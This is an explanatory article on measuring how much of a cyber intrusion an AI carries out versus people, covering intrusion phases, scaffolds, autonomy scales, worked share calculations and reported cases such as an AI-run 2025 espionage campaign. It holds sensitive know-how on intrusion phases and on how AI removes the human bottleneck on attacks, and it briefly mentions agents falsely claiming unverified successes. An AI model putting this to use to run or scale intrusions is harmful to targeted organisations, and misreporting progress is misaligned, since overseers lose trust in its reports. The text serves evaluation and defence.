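# Measuring how much of a cyber intrusion an AI carries out and how much people do

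## What is being measured, and why it matters who does which part

An intrusion is an unauthorised operation against a computer network, from choosing the target to taking data or causing damage. For most of computing's history, people did the skilled work and used software to speed up particular tasks. AI models can now do much of that skilled work, including probing a network, writing code to run against it, reading the results and deciding what to try next. When Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the second *International AI Safety Report*, people and AI still mostly shared the work, which they can divide in many ways. An attacker may type every command and occasionally ask a chatbot for advice, or may just name a target and return later to a folder of stolen files.

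Measuring an AI's share of a cyber intrusion means recording which parts a person did and which the AI did, then reducing that record to a figure that can be compared across operations. The best-known figure of this kind is an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign in 2025. Nobody can interpret that estimate without knowing what the company counted.

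### The phases of an intrusion

Security analysts divide an intrusion into phases, each with one purpose and several steps. One widely used division is the "intrusion kill chain", which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. In their account, an attacker has to get something harmful across a boundary the victim trusts, establish a presence on the other side, and work from there towards a goal. They called it a chain because a failure at any link stops the whole operation.

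Somebody first decides whom to attack and why. The target may be a single ministry whose correspondence an intelligence service wants, or any company that runs a certain piece of outdated software. Hutchins and colleagues include this choice in reconnaissance. A measure of who did what should treat it separately, because it can take very little time but sets the purpose of everything that follows.

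Reconnaissance means gathering information about the target, and much of it is reading and sorting. The attacker tries to find out who works there, what technology the organisation uses, which of its machines can be reached from the internet, and where the weak points might be.

Initial access is when an attacker first gets into a system. The attacker may deceive an employee, log in with a stolen password or exploit a software flaw. The attacker then usually installs something that preserves this access and sets up a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machine.

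The first machine an attacker enters seldom holds what they want, so they next move through the network. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, uses the term "lateral movement" for entering and controlling further systems, often by way of several machines and accounts. Along the way, attackers map the network, collect passwords and try to gain higher permissions. This phase is hard to plan fully in advance because attackers learn something about where to go next from each machine.

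Data collection means finding and gathering the files worth taking, which requires some judgement about their value. Exfiltration means copying that data out of the network, commonly after encrypting it. An attacker who wants to cause damage would instead delete or corrupt data at this point.

Other lists divide the same events differently. The kill chain has seven phases, three of which (preparing the harmful file, delivering it and triggering it) fall largely under initial access here. MITRE now lists hiding from defenders and disabling their security tools as two separate categories, although an attacker may do either at almost any time. Because phase lists are conventions, a statement that AI handled "five of six phases" depends on which six were chosen. Even on an agreed list, five of six is far from a whole intrusion, because if the AI cannot complete the remaining phase, a person has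 to, or the operation fails.

### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software lets it run tools in a loop. The model proposes a command, the software executes it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. Bengio and colleagues similarly define an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks and use tools with little or no human oversight.

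The scaffold is the software, tools and instructions that people build around the model so that it can work this way. Without one, a model that knows a great deal about hacking may be unable to hack. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, analysed the 2025 campaign in a memo, *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*. According to the memo, the commercial coding agent that the attackers used could not have run such an operation alone, and they built a custom scaffold for it, mostly from commercial or open-source components.

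The scaffold complicates any account of who did the work, because people designed it before the operation began, and a log that starts with the first command doesn't record their labour. Test scores are ambiguous in the same way, because they measure a model together with a particular scaffold and budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new models for their hacking ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI explains that it deliberately uses a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per task. The cap keeps results comparable from year to year, but it understates what the models can do. On longer exercises, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably have kept rising beyond that.

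### Capability, uplift and autonomy

Discussions of AI and hacking often run together three properties that need different evidence.

Capability is whether an AI can do a task at all, under stated conditions. Testers commonly measure it with capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. Uplift is how much the AI helps a person. To measure it, researchers give AI to one group and withhold it from another, then compare the results. If 40 percent of the first group finish a task and 30 percent of the second, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Autonomy is how much of an operation the AI carries out without a person, and the evidence for it is a record of who did each step.

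Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use slightly different categories in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They distinguish "capability uplift," which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift," which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale. They list the risks from autonomous systems separately from both.

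Two studies from the research organisation RAND show that uplift and autonomy can differ widely. The earlier one, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial run between September 2025 and January 2026. In it, 157 people were set a series of hacking challenges, and half of them had access to leading AI models. On three complete attack chains, the uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, novices with AI did better by 18 percentage points and technically trained participants by 5, but hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

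In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the same team (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without human participants. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars in fees. People stepped in only to deal with processes that had hung, so the AI did nearly all of the work.

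The comparison is imperfect because the agent ran on newer models than the participants had used, and the participants had used theirs as chatbots. Half of the participants with AI access also had a model refuse to answer at some point. Still, the two results show why an uplift figure cannot replace an autonomy figure. A trial of people with chatbots also measures the people, including their ability to ask useful questions and act on the answers. An agent that doesn't need that help can work from start to finish, even if its predecessor appears to add almost nothing when people use it.

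An AI with hardly any autonomy may still help an expert a great deal, for example by writing one difficult piece of code while the expert does everything else by hand.

Capability and autonomy are easy to confuse, partly because testers use the word "autonomous" for both. AISI estimates that under its test conditions Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Nobody helps the model during these tasks, so the result measures what it can do alone. An autonomy share describes how much an AI did alone in a particular operation, which also depends on how much the people in charge let it do. A low share is only weak evidence that a model lacks capability, because those people may insist on approving every step of an attack that the AI could have finished without them.

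### Automation and autonomy

Hackers used automation long before language models existed. Early computer worms spread between machines without human control, and Hutchins and colleagues observed that intruders typically used an automated tool to assemble the harmful file they sent. A test that measured only the absence of human involvement would give a worm a score of 100 percent.

An agent chooses its next step as it goes, whereas a worm follows steps written in advance. The roboticist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches thought the security industry's marketing was blurring this difference, and he addressed it in *Cybersecurity AI* in June 2025. He defines automation as the execution of predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system has to perceive its surroundings, reason under uncertainty and adapt its actions to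 situations its designers never explicitly programmed. For example, an older vulnerability scanner crawls through a website and flags whatever matches a list of known problems, while an agent can decide which part of the site looks promising, write a test for it and interpret the result.

His definition depends on qualities such as "understanding" that are hard to observe from outside. For measurement, it is mostly enough to check whether somebody fixed the next step before the run started. If so, the step is automation, and whoever wrote the script made the choice. If the system picked the step based on what it had just found, the system made the choice. Many real steps are mixed, as when an agent decides to run a script that a person supplied.

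Mayoral-Vilches also argues that products sold as autonomous often involve people in less visible roles. His main example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which researchers report flaws to companies. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches counts anyone who can veto a result as part of the system. He works on a rival system, so he is not neutral, and XBOW's makers said the review was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which leaves open whether the AI needed it. Unlike the single label "autonomous", a record that lists the search as the AI's work and the review as a person's can accommodate both views.

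His assessment of the state of the art has become outdated faster than the distinction he drew. He placed the best systems of mid-2025 in the middle of a six-level scale and called full autonomy aspirational. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote that AI systems could not yet execute cyberattacks autonomously. By May a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to get through. It finished one, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Both ranges begin after someone has gained initial access, and neither has defenders, so they test the later phases of an intrusion under conditions that favor the attacker.

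### Who uses the measurement

Developers use this measurement to judge, before releasing a new model, what it would add to an attacker's capabilities. Many have published safety frameworks that commit them to extra protections once a model crosses a set threshold, and Ee, Rosen and colleagues report in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that leading developers have begun to trigger their own cybersecurity thresholds. For this purpose, knowing which phases of an attack a model can carry out matters more than an overall score. Rodriguez and colleagues identified seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then looked for the bottleneck in each, the phase that demands the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers. They reason that AI changes the economics of an attack most when it makes a demanding phase easier. They also found that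 existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected phases such as reconnaissance, where models showed considerable promise.

AISI, a government institute, tracks how quickly models' cyber abilities are improving to inform how governments prepare. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models it tested beat that pace. AISI also measures how long the same abilities take to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A later AISI analysis put that delay at 4 to 7 months, which is roughly how long defenders have before developers can no longer limit who has these abilities.

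Threat analysts need terms to describe how people and AI divided the work in past attacks. IAPS explained that the 2025 campaign was new because people had moved from operating to supervising, and spent their time selecting targets, reviewing the agent's findings and approving its next steps.

### Labour as the limit on attacks

All of them care about the answer because human labour and skill have limited how many intrusions can run at once. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the malware used in serious espionage especially required manual interaction, with intruders' "hands on the keyboard" inside the victim's network. IAPS describes human operators spending hours or days on the steps of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues add that complex attacks have largely been limited to well-resourced groups because they require so much time, expertise and infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues point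 out that full automation would remove the human bottleneck and could allow attacks on a much greater scale.

Some simple arithmetic shows how sharply the limit can move. Suppose a group has *H* hours of skilled labour a week and each intrusion needs *h* of them. It can run *H/h* intrusions at once. If AI takes over a fraction *s* of the human hours, the number becomes

*H* / ((1 − *s*) × *h*).

With 400 hours available and 100 needed for each intrusion, the group can run 4 intrusions without AI. It can run 20 at *s* = 0.8, 40 at 0.9, and 400 at 0.99, so going from 80 to 90 percent doubles its capacity. At some point other factors would limit the group, such as the supply of vulnerable targets or the cost of running the models. The formula also holds only if *s* is the share of human working time that the AI saves. An AI that performs 90 percent of the actions may save much less than 90 percent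 of the hours, particularly if somebody has to check its work.

The hours of work left to people also differ in how much skill they require. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months, and if people have to do that part, few groups can manage it, however much of the rest the AI does. In RAND's second study, people only had to deal with a program that had hung, which requires no knowledge of hacking.

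## Recording who did what at each step

An investigator compiles the record of who did each step from the log of the agent's commands, the operators' messages to the agent, and any records or memories people have of their own work. This requires several choices, and investigators who choose differently can get different shares of AI and human work from the same events.

### Choosing the steps

A whole phase is usually too coarse to be one row of the record, because movement through a network can take days, and a person and an AI may take over from each other several times. Single commands tend to be too fine, because an agent may send a failing command twenty times with small changes, and counting commands would record these attempts as twenty pieces of work.

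The AI's share of the same work can change with how the investigator divides it into steps. Suppose an AI maps the machines near the one it controls and then finds a password. A person uses the password to log in to a second machine, and the AI checks what the new account can reach. The AI did three of the four steps, or 75 percent. If the investigator splits the mapping into seven separate scans, the AI did nine of ten steps, or 90 percent. If the investigator merges everything into one step called "reach the second machine", both the AI and the person took part in that step, so the AI's share depends entirely on the rule for mixed steps.

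Published lists of phases differ in the same way. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) started from four phases in a standard for penetration testing, in which professionals break into a client's network to check its defences. It expanded these into seven stages: reconnaissance, scanning, vulnerability discovery, exploitation, post-exploitation, persistence and exfiltration. An AI that found a weak point but stopped before breaking in would have done 3 of these 7 stages, but only 1 of 6 on a list that puts all the searching under reconnaissance and counts the choice of target as a phase.

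MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue allows even more variation, because it has broad categories with many narrower techniques beneath them. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024), a talk for MITRE, presented one test scenario that covered all 14 broad categories then in ATT&CK and 46 of the narrower entries. One investigator could record such an attack in 14 rows and another in 46.

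The right step size depends on what the record is for. A practical rule is to start a new row when the purpose of the work changes or the work passes from one party to the other, and to keep repeated attempts at the same thing in one row. The investigator should settle on the rule before applying it, because anyone who expects a high AI share can easily produce one by splitting the AI's steps and merging the person's. Keeping the raw log lets others regroup the steps and see how much the AI's share changes.

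Each row also needs evidence that the step worked, because a record that relies on the agent's own reports will credit it with steps that never happened. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a paper that tests agents on movement between machines, describes agents confidently claiming things they had not checked, such as that a password was valid or a tool was present. Fully autonomous agents could also use up substantial resources on early planning and reconnaissance before making any verified progress. The researchers therefore paired every task with an explicit signal of success and used an AI judge to score completion. They caution that plausible output can fool the judge too unless each check looks for a concrete trace.

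### Who gathered, analysed, decided and executed

Even within a single step, "the AI did it" can mean several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from engineering psychology, helps to separate them. It was meant to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation instead of one.

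Moving to another machine inside a network involves gathering information (listing the machines within reach), analysis (working out which of them probably holds the wanted files), deciding which machine to enter and how, and executing the commands. One AI may do the gathering and analysis and leave the rest to a person. Another may be given a machine and a method and only execute the commands. Both help with the step, but only the first saves the person from having to understand the network.

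To describe how far the automation goes, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale that Sheridan first published with William Verplank in 1978. The scale is outlined below.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
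| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The ten-level scale mostly concerns decisions and actions. For gathering and analyzing information, Parasuraman and colleagues described a looser range from fully manual to fully automatic. For each step, an investigator usually only needs to enter "person" or "AI" under each of the four functions, and to add the level where both had a part in the decision.

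The functions are hard to separate in an AI agent's work. Shahriar and colleagues describe an agent's working loop in eight stages, including reasoning, planning, action selection and reflection, and a model can go through several of these in one stretch of text. This matters little when the AI does everything, because all four entries are the same. Recording the functions separately is most useful when a person takes over one of them, which often leaves a trace, such as a pasted result or a click on an approval button.

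Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An operator who no longer types commands may instead spend hours reading what the agent found. A log of the agent's commands doesn't record that work, so the investigator has to ask about it or enter it as unknown.

### Human roles and three hard cases

A human role is what a person contributes to a step. People can choose the goal, plan the order of the steps, execute them, correct the agent when it goes wrong, approve what it proposes, or supply material in advance. One person may fill several of these roles at once. Approval happens at a decision point, where the operation waits for a person. An intervention is any human input after the run has started, including corrections and approvals but not goals or instructions written beforehand.

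Roles are harder to assign when a person's formal part in a step differs from what they contributed to it. For example, an operator may only type the commands an AI proposes. The AI has run no tools, so it would score zero on a count of executed actions. In the fourfold record, the operator executed the step, while the AI analysed the situation and in effect decided what to do. The operator probably gathered the information too, because a chatbot without tools has only what the user copies into it. If the operator understands the commands and sometimes refuses one, they are also approving. If they can't judge the commands, they contribute labour but no skill, and a simple program that passed the commands along could replace them.

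An operator who approves everything unread still formally decides, since nothing happens without their consent, so the step sits at level 5 of the ten. In practice, though, the AI's choice always stands. The fairest entry is "AI proposed, person approved", along with the facts that might distinguish a careful approval from an automatic one: how long the person took, whether they opened the details, and how many proposals they turned down. A person who never refused anything was not necessarily careless, because the proposals may all have been sound. Even approving without reading takes some human labour.

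In the third case, a person writes the playbook, the set of instructions the agent follows, and nobody intervenes during the run, so the log lists only the AI's actions. For each step, the investigator should check whether the playbook had already specified what to do. If it did, the person made the decision in advance and the AI carried it out. If the playbook offered a range of techniques and the agent chose one based on what it had found, the AI made the decision.

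Playbooks can greatly affect the outcome. *Autonomous Adversary* compares fully autonomous agents, "self-scaffolded" agents, and a mode in which experts defined the task. The agents acted more like junior operators following explicit instructions than like professionals. When experts had not defined the task, the agents' plans varied more from run to run, and the agents sometimes moved on when the evidence for the previous step was inconclusive. An expert who prepares the task can therefore do part of the planning that would appear in a log as the AI's work.

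It is less clear how many hours to count for such preparation. A playbook that took 40 hours to write adds 40 hours of human work to an operation if the group uses it once, but only 2 hours per operation if the group uses it in 20. The record should therefore note who wrote the material, how long it took, and whether they wrote it for this target or for general use. People also spent time making publicly available tools, but human hackers use those tools too, so it is reasonable to list them without counting their authors' time.

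### An invented example

The table below records an invented intrusion in six phases. The hours are what an expert would need to do the work without AI, and they total 50.

| Phase | Expert hours | Gathered information | Analysed it | Decided | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | 4 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Reconnaissance | 10 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Initial access | 12 | AI | AI | AI proposed, person approved | AI |
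| Movement inside the network: AI's part | 12 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Movement inside the network: person's part | 4 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Data collection | 6 | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Exfiltration | 2 | AI | AI | Person | AI |

Movement inside the network takes two rows because a person did 4 of its 16 hours by hand. A single row would have to read "both", which would hide how the person and the AI divided the work. At the end, a person chose which files to take from a set the AI had gathered, and the AI copied those out.

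Approving the initial access and choosing the files took the person a few minutes each, too little to appear in the hours column. But the person could have ended the operation at either point. The table leaves out the time people spent building the scaffold or watching the agent work. It also can't show whether the person's 4 hours of movement were necessary, because the AI might have managed that part if they had let it try.

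### Scales that use a single level

Compiling a record like this takes effort and access to logs, and many writers instead assign one level of autonomy to a whole system. Mayoral-Vilches, for example, modelled his 0-to-5 scale on the car industry's levels of driving automation. Level 0 means working without any tools, which he considers practically impossible. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and uses conventional hacking tools. At Level 2, an AI suggests plans and a person carries them out. At Level 3, the AI can run complete attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs a person to handle unusual cases and check results. Level 4 systems aim to handle a whole security assessment with minimal human help, and a Level 5 system would do so under all conditions.

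Mayoral-Vilches also lists which of four tasks (planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating) an AI performs by itself at each level. Mitigating means applying countermeasures, which is a defender's job. The list omits moving through a network and taking data. By this list, an AI that carried out an entire theft alone would stay at Level 3, because an attacker has no reason to fix the victim's flaws. Levels 4 and 5 have identical entries, so only the descriptions of the levels separate them. The AI also takes over planning before any other task on this scale, so an operation in which a person plans and the AI executes has no natural place on it.

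*CAI Fluency*, a later paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025), adds another ambiguity. It matches Levels 0 to 2 to "automation", 2 to 4 to "augmentation" and 4 to 5 to "agency", which are three ways of working with AI. Because the ranges overlap, the person using a Level 4 system may make the final call or may only oversee an AI that works independently. A step-by-step record would have different entries under "decided" for these two arrangements.

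Shahriar and colleagues use four levels of autonomy. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, and Level 1 systems assist a human operator as copilots. Level 2 systems carry out parts of a workflow but need approval at critical decision points, and Level 3 systems plan and execute from end to end with little or no human intervention. The researchers classified 47 offensive systems in their survey, which was first posted in October 2025 and has since been revised to include 2026 work. They placed 39 at Level 3, 5 at Level 2 and 3 at Level 1. The 35 defensive systems were spread much more widely, with only 5 at Level 3.

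The survey states that these levels describe the authority designers meant a system to have, and that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model. The figure of 39 of 47 therefore describes what researchers set out to build. "End to end" also need not mean a whole intrusion. Of all the application papers that Shahriar and colleagues mapped, 50 covered exploitation, but only 13 covered anything after it and 3 covered exfiltration, so nearly all of the 39 systems must have reached Level 3 on some shorter task. One exception is Incalmo, which can steal data across simulated networks. Its model specifies a task, and a layer of software that people prepared handles the low-level commands. The Level 3 label does not show that division.

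The survey also reports that 17 percent of offensive systems retain some form of human approval, compared with 86 percent of defensive ones. These percentages add no independent evidence about oversight, because the researchers assumed that every system below Level 3 has an approval gate.

The same level number can also mean different things on the two scales. VulnBot, a penetration-testing system with several specialised agents, is at Level 3 on both. Mayoral-Vilches classes it as "semi-automated" and dependent on people for validation, while Shahriar and colleagues class it among the systems that autonomously plan and execute multi-stage attacks.

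MITRE's OCCULT framework avoids some of this by describing each test along several dimensions. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presents the framework as an alternative to all-or-nothing tests of whether a model is dangerous. Designers specify which offensive capability a test covers, how much reasoning it demands, and the "use case", meaning the part the model would play in an operation (Kouremetis and colleagues, 2024 talk). SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats* describes scenarios ranging from an AI that helps prepare a deception for a human attacker to one that carries out entire attacks itself.

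The use case affects what a score means. One of MITRE's tests consists of multiple-choice questions about attack scenarios, and the talk classes it under "knowledge assistant". Kouremetis and colleagues found that the model DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly. That result is evidence about the model's value as an adviser, but much less about whether it could carry out the steps of an attack. A different test puts the model in a simulated network, where it has to choose actions and move between machines. The talk classes that test as "co-orchestration", in which the model helps run the operation.

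However, OCCULT classifies tests, and a real operation may involve several use cases at once. In the invented intrusion above, the AI worked alone during reconnaissance, needed permission for initial access and took no part in choosing the target. "Co-orchestration" fairly describes the whole intrusion, but it would fit equally well if the person had done most of the movement and the AI only a little.

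The numbered scales have the same problem with this example. On the survey's scale the intrusion is at Level 2, because the AI needed approval at critical points. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale it is at most Level 3, because he holds that any required human click rules out a higher level. If the AI had done only the reconnaissance and the final copying, with a person approving both and doing everything else by hand, the survey's level would still be 2, although the person would have taken on another 30 hours of expert work. If instead the division of labour had stayed the same but the AI could break in and choose the files without asking, the person would have saved a few minutes, and the operation could have moved from Level 2 to Level 3.

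## Computing an autonomy share, and why the base changes the answer

An autonomy share is the part of an operation that the AI carried without a person, divided by the whole operation. Both numbers need the same unit, which is the base:

autonomy share = AI's part of the base / whole of the base

With two more facts, we can measure the invented intrusion from the previous section on five bases. Suppose its log holds 1,000 actions, 20 of them made by people, and that 10 hours passed from the start of target selection to the last copied file, with a person working during 1 of those hours. An expert starting from nothing would have needed far longer than an hour for the human steps, but these people reused a list of targets and some scripts from an earlier operation.

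| Base | Formula | Invented intrusion | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | AI's actions / all actions | 980 / 1,000 | 98% |
| Clock time | Hours in which no person worked / all hours | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Expert-equivalent effort | Expert hours for the AI's steps / expert hours for all steps | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Phases | Phases with no human involvement / all phases | 2 / 6 | 33% |
| Committing decisions | Decisions the AI took / all decisions that commit the operation | 1 / 5 | 20% |

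The AI's share of this one intrusion is anywhere from 20 to 98 percent, and the arithmetic is correct in every row.

### What each base measures and what inflates it

A count of actions shows who operated the tools, which is useful to a defender who wants to know how much of the activity on a network will arrive at machine speed. But the count gives every action the same weight. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the company Writer, defines an "Autonomy Index" as 1 minus the ratio of human interventions to steps. In its example, people intervene in 5 of the 50 steps of a financial audit, so the index is 90 percent. It would still be 90 percent if each intervention had taken an accountant a full day.

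An agent's share on this base also rises when it takes more actions, even if they fail. If the agent in the invented intrusion had made another 1,000 failed attempts, its share would have risen from 98 to 99 percent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a related problem with its sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by AI agents. Work that involves many calls in a row, such as repeated edits to a file, carries more weight in such a sample than work that needs only a few.

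Clock time shows how long people were free to do something else, but any delay raises the AI's share. If the agent had sat idle for 8 hours overnight until someone approved its next step, people would have worked 1 hour of 18, and the AI's share would have risen to 94 percent. A faster agent gets a lower share. If it had finished its 9 hours of work in 1 hour, its share would have been only 50 percent. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how organisations use AI, deals with part of this problem by counting only the hours an agent is actively running. Treating supervision as free time also inflates the share. If somebody had watched the agent for 3 of its 9 hours, counting those hours as human work would lower the share to 60 percent.

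Expert-equivalent effort weights each step by how long an expert would need for it without AI. It comes closest of the five to measuring how much skilled labour the AI replaced, so it suits anyone who worries that a shortage of skilled labour will no longer limit the number of attacks. However, somebody has to estimate the hours. AISI estimated that its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network would take 20 human hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or 69 percent, but those steps could account for much more or less than 69 percent of the 20 hours because the steps differ in difficulty.

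Assuming a slow expert for every step doesn't change the autonomy share, because doubling every time estimate leaves the ratio the same. Uneven errors do change it, such as when the estimator overestimates the time for the AI's steps and underestimates it for the person's, or counts reconnaissance that the operation never used.

The rule for mixed steps matters more in this example. In the 80 percent figure, a step counts as the AI's only if the AI executed it and also made or proposed the choice. Copying the files therefore counts as human, because a person chose them, and the human total is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 hours. If the investigator looks only at who executed each step, the human total drops to 8 hours and the AI's share rises to 84 percent. If any human involvement makes a step human, the 12 hours of initial access count as human too, which raises the human total to 22 hours and lowers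 the AI's share to 56 percent.

A committing decision is one that people cannot easily take back or that fixes what happens next. The invented intrusion has five: which organisation to attack, whether to break in, which machines to enter during the AI's part of the movement, which to enter during the person's part, and which files to take. The AI made only the third. This base shows who directed the intrusion. Two recent papers on other uses of AI agents count something similar. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, divides the number of points where a person must act by the number of consequential decisions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can execute without asking for approval.

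The AI's share depends heavily on how the investigator lists the decisions. If the AI entered ten machines on its own and each entry is listed as a separate decision, the AI made 10 of 14 decisions, or 71 percent. Counting approved decisions as human can make the AI's share too low. The decision to break in counts as human because a person approved it, but the AI had proposed it. Crediting it to the AI would double the AI's share from 20 to 40 percent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when approvals are a formality, an agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level.

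Counting phases is the strictest of the five methods, because a single human click disqualifies a phase. Only reconnaissance and data collection qualify. The count is useful for finding the parts of an intrusion that could already run with nobody present, but it doesn't show how little the person may have done in the other phases. The share also depends on the list of phases. Leaving out the choice of target makes it 2 of 5, or 40 percent. Splitting reconnaissance into three phases, as some published lists do, makes it 4 of 8, or 50 percent.

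### Rates, stretches and fan-out

Human involvement can also be measured without computing a share. The simplest such measure is the intervention rate, the number of interventions divided by the hours the operation ran. In the invented intrusion, people stepped in three times after the agent had started: to approve the break-in, to take over some of the movement, and to choose the files. Over 10 hours, that is 0.3 interventions an hour. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, gives versions per run and per step instead of per hour.

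An intervention rate leaves out how long each intervention lasted, and an operator can lower it by bundling requests. Kolluri and colleagues describe an agent that receives an email with ten tasks, each of which needs permission. A person can approve ten separate actions or vouch for the email once, which permits the same ten actions with a tenth of the interventions. The rate also doesn't show whether the work was good. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, uses the human share of steps only to measure the effort and intensity of human involvement. It has a separate score for tasks that fail without a person and succeed with one.

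The longest stretch without a person shows how long an agent worked before it needed someone or someone chose to step in. The three interventions in the example divide the 9 unattended hours into four stretches, so the longest lasted between 2 hours 15 minutes and nearly 9 hours. The autonomy share is the same anywhere in that range.

Anthropic has published both kinds of measure for Claude Code. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures are nearly a year old and mostly concern ordinary programming.

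Anthropic also warns against comparing them with estimates that one of its models could complete tasks of nearly five hours. Five hours is how long a person would need for those tasks, and the agent may run for much less time. The same confusion is possible with intrusions, because an agent that works alone for 30 minutes may do several days of expert work in that time, or very little.

Robotics researchers wanted to know how many machines one person could look after, and their measures carry over well to agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compare this with interaction effort, roughly the time a person spends on the robot before leaving it again. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, follows from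 the two:

fan-out = (human time + unattended time) / human time

The invented intrusion takes 1 hour of human time and runs unattended for 9 hours, so its fan-out is 10. One operator could in principle keep ten such intrusions going. Fan-out equals 1 / (1 − clock-time share), so the two measures carry the same information, and an idle or slow agent inflates both. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time.

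They also found that people intervene sooner when they don't trust a robot, so a log of a cautious operator understates how long the agent could have continued alone. Human time is hard to measure too, because most of it is thinking. The person has to choose which robot needs help, work out what has happened to it, plan a response and give the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich expect choosing a robot and working out what has happened to it to take longer as the number of robots grows, so an operator with ten intrusions would probably spend more than an hour on each. As one alternative, they suggest giving somebody more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working effectively at any moment. Olsen and Wood later developed ways of measuring this directly, in *Fan-out*.

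### The speed limit set by the human part

If AI takes over most of an intrusion, the parts left to people limit how much faster it can finish. Suppose the work used to take time *T*, one step after another. A share *a* of it now happens instantly, and the rest is as slow as before. The new time is (1 − *a*) × *T*, so the speed-up is

*T* / ((1 − *a*) × *T*) = 1 / (1 − *a*).

If the AI's share is 80 percent, the intrusion can be at most 5 times faster, and at 90 percent, at most 10 times. The AI's work takes some time, so the gain is smaller. If the AI's share is *a* and it does that work *k* times faster than people did, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*). With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 20, that is about 4.2.

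The argument comes from Amdahl (1967), who was sceptical of plans to speed up computers by joining many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions executed went on managing data, and this work apparently had to run in sequence. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors shared the remaining work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in chip design. If engineers spend 20 percent of their time writing a design, an AI that writes it 20 times faster makes the whole job 1.235 times faster.

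As in the earlier formula for how many intrusions a group can run, the share must be of the original working time, not of actions. Expert-equivalent effort comes closest to that. The 90 percent share of clock time is misleading here because it describes the operation after the AI has joined. It shows that the present operation would run 10 times faster if the AI were instant, not how much faster it already is than people working alone.

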